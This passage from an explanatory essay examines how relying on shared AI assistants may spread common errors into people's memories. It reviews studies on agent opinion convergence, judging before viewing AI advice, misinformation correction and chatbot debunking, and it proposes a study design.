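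Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this need for more independent data is unavoidable. Their theorem is about programs that sort cases into two classes, so it doesn't show how often real assistants share a gap. But it explains why asking three assistants trained on the same Wikipedia article may be little better than asking one. A local archive would be a more useful second source.

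Letting AI systems discuss a question before they answer can remove whatever independence they have. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* tested this with 25 agents that had different jobs and opinions but all ran on the same small model. The agents discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections for ten rounds. In a comparison condition, each agent saw only its own earlier replies. The researchers repeated this with three models and three kinds of network, scored the agents' opinions from −1 to 1, and measured their variance.

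| | Average variance of opinions |
|---|---|
| After the first round | 0.57 |
| After ten rounds alone | 0.32 |
| After ten rounds of discussion | 0.11 |
| After ten rounds with the most effective remedy | 0.23 |

Groups ended with less variety than the same agents did alone in 98 of 108 runs. In 53 runs, every agent that still had an opinion was on the same side, so the agents were not just moving toward a middle position.

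The most effective remedy hid the speakers' names, merged near-duplicate arguments and had each agent answer twice, with the order of the two sides' arguments reversed the second time. An agent changed its opinion only if both answers moved in the same direction. This remedy doubled the remaining variance, but the agents still lost more variety than when left alone. The three remedies mostly delayed the loss by about one round.

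These were small AI models debating questions with no correct answer, and people may behave differently. Still, for anyone who uses several AI systems as a check, it is sensible to collect each system's answer before it sees the others'. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, using local assistants or retraining more slowly can also protect independent information, but only under the conditions described earlier.

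### Answering before asking

Users can protect themselves to some extent by deciding what they think before they read an assistant's answer. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, 160 of whom received AI recommendations about 12 classroom scenarios. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation treated the student's silence as a lack of engagement and suggested calling on students at random.

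Half of the recommendations agreed with a panel of experts and half were misleading. One group chose a teaching plan and a reason for it before seeing the recommendation, and could then change both. The other group saw the recommendation before choosing.

| | Judged first | Saw the recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading recommendation: gave the experts' answer | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Misleading recommendation: copied it completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
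| Good recommendation: gave the experts' answer | 65.2% | 66.2% |

If participants chose independently, judging first would also lower the chance that two of them copied the same misleading recommendation, from 22% to 7%.

The difference for good recommendations was not significant, but the confidence interval includes a loss of roughly 12 percentage points. People who have committed to an answer may be slower to give it up when the assistant is right. The method also takes more effort, and users who know nothing about a siege can only guess.

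Recalling an event before reading about it is riskier. In *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* (2017), Thomas, Gordon and colleagues showed students an episode of the television series *24*. One group then answered 33 questions about it while another played Tetris. Both groups then read a summary with 11 false details, such as a terrorist using a chloroform rag when he had used a syringe in the episode.

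When the final test came straight afterwards, students who had answered the early questions gave the false detail 34% of the time, compared with 23% for those who had played Tetris. The questions had probably made them pay more attention to the parts of the summary they had been asked about. In a second experiment, the final test came 48 hours later. The groups no longer differed in how often they gave false details, and those who had answered the early questions got 60% of all answers right, compared with 46% for the other group.

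Waiting does not always remove the harm. Thomas and colleagues cite one experiment in which early recall still made people more suggestible after a week, and another in which a warning about the later account eliminated the problem. The safest way to recall first is therefore probably to write down what one remembers, read the assistant's account knowing it may contain errors, and compare the two.

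Early recall is more clearly helpful when witnesses aren't given false information afterward. A week after witnesses answered questions from Dando and Adam's chatbot, 89% of the details they recalled were accurate, compared with 85% for witnesses who had answered no early questions.

Neutral questions may also help when users ask them. "How did the robbers arrive?" gives an assistant less to agree with than "What colour was the robbers' car?" *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer viewpoints when they have information about a user's belief, so someone who asks about a strike without first criticising the strikers should get a broader answer. This finding does not show that neutral questions improve what users remember, because it concerns only what assistants write.

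Visible sources let users check an answer, but Melumad and Yun's experiment showed that few people follow the links. Checking also fails if the linked page contains the same mistake. Assistants would help more if they pointed out where their sources disagree, because users would then have a reason to check.

### Correcting what people already remember

Correcting the assistant's figure for the siege's death toll helps everyone who asks afterward, but people who asked last month still have the wrong number, and nothing prompts them to ask again.

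Even people who hear a clear and credible correction may keep relying on the misinformation, a tendency called the continued influence effect. For example, a man might read that a siege killed 8,000 people and conclude that these deaths caused the town's decline. When he learns that the true figure was 800, he may accept it and still blame the siege.

In *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking*, debunking a misleading article only partly removed its influence. Only debunking combined with an advance explanation of why AI can mislead removed it entirely. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no detectable effect on how much people relied on the article.

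Warnings seem to work better for events that people witnessed. According to *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, many kinds of warning reliably reduce the misinformation effect, including warnings that come after the misinformation. A witness to a robbery who learns that an account of it was unreliable can search their own memory, but someone who learned about a siege only from an assistant has no memory of the event to search. This may be one reason why warnings about bias did not protect people who wrote with opinionated assistants.

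The wording of a correction also affects how long it lasts. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* found that people's belief in false headlines fell after a correction and then partly recovered. The most lasting corrections stated both the false detail and the true one, although the advantage over other formats was small. "The siege killed 800 people, not 8,000" should therefore work better than an answer that gives only the new figure.

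A company that stores conversations could in principle find the people who received a particular error and send them a correction, which a newspaper can't do for its readers. But the company would have to search private conversations, and notices about every small mistake would soon annoy people.

The law requires little of this. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about themselves corrected, but that right does not extend to errors about historical facts, such as the death toll of a siege. The EU's AI Act requires chatbot providers to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, but it has no general rule requiring providers to vary answers or notify people who received a wrong one.

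### Using an assistant to correct beliefs

Assistants can also correct false beliefs, including some that people hold strongly. In experiments that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024, people who believed a conspiracy theory described it to a chatbot, which argued against their specific reasons for believing it. Their belief fell substantially, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

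In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand replicated the immediate effect with 2,193 Americans and tested what causes it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to GPT-4 in the first experiment or GPT-5.2 in the second.

| What participants received | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Conversation meant to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
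| Shorter replies | 13.8 |
| Advance notice that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Persuasion without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One message tailored to their belief | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more, so it could have missed smaller ones between the other versions. Trust in AI made the conversations somewhat more effective, but they also worked on people with little trust in it.

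Other replications also found that the effect doesn't depend on people deferring to a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found the effect even when participants thought they were talking to a person. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* concludes that chatbots succeed despite being seen as AI.

Most believers were not fully persuaded. In the second experiment, 23% of those who had leaned towards their theory leaned against it after the standard conversation. The researchers also had participants state the belief and told the chatbot to argue against it, whereas in everyday use, a person who has the wrong death toll in mind has no reason to mention it. An assistant also can't correct its own errors, so this remedy works best on false beliefs that came from somewhere else.

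### A study that could detect shared errors

To find out whether a remedy is needed and whether it works, researchers would have to track what the same people remember over time. Comparing assistant users with non-users would not be enough, because users tend to be younger and may differ in what they already know. A better study would follow both groups and randomly assign some people to different ways of looking things up.

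| Group | How members look up the chosen events |
|---|---|
| Non-users | As they normally would |
| Regular users | As they normally would |
| One assistant (random assignment) | Everyone uses the same assistant |
| Several assistants (random assignment) | Each person uses one of five |
| Web search (random assignment) | Search results without AI-generated answers |

The researchers would choose 20 recent and historical events and include little-known accounts, such as that of the villagers' deportation. They would put the same questions to the assistants many times and note every false detail in the answers. The memory checklist would contain true details, those false details, and equally plausible false details that no assistant had given. The researchers would use the last kind to measure how often people make such mistakes without an assistant's influence.

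Participants would write down what they remembered before looking anything up, then again after a day, a month and six months. Each time, each person would answer questions about only some of the events, because the questions can strengthen memories or plant details. The researchers would save every answer the assistants gave and calculate mnemonic similarity separately for true and false details.

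Saving the answers matters because, as *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) points out, low diversity does not by itself show why people agree. They may agree because the evidence supports one answer. The paper also recommends distinguishing between people receiving similar material from AI and people interpreting different material in similar ways. If people who used the same assistant had more false details in common than people who used different ones, the shared assistant would be the likely cause. If both groups had equally many in common, but more than the web-search group, the assistants probably make the same errors.

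The groups would need to be fairly large. If 10% of the web-search group and 14% of the one-assistant group remembered a particular false detail after a month, the researchers would need about 1,030 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the researchers didn't assign topics, the study would be impractical for obscure events. For example, if only 1% of users asked about the siege, and the answer raised their chance of remembering a false detail by 16 percentage points, the researchers would need more than 550,000 people in each group for the same chance of detecting the effect.

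After the six-month test, everyone would receive the same accurate account, which names and corrects the false details. *Adaptive Complementarity* proposes a similar step, in which people who have been using different systems all switch to the same one. Participants would take a final test some weeks later. If people who had shared an assistant's error recovered more slowly than people who had made the same mistake on their own, this would be direct evidence that a common source makes errors harder to correct.
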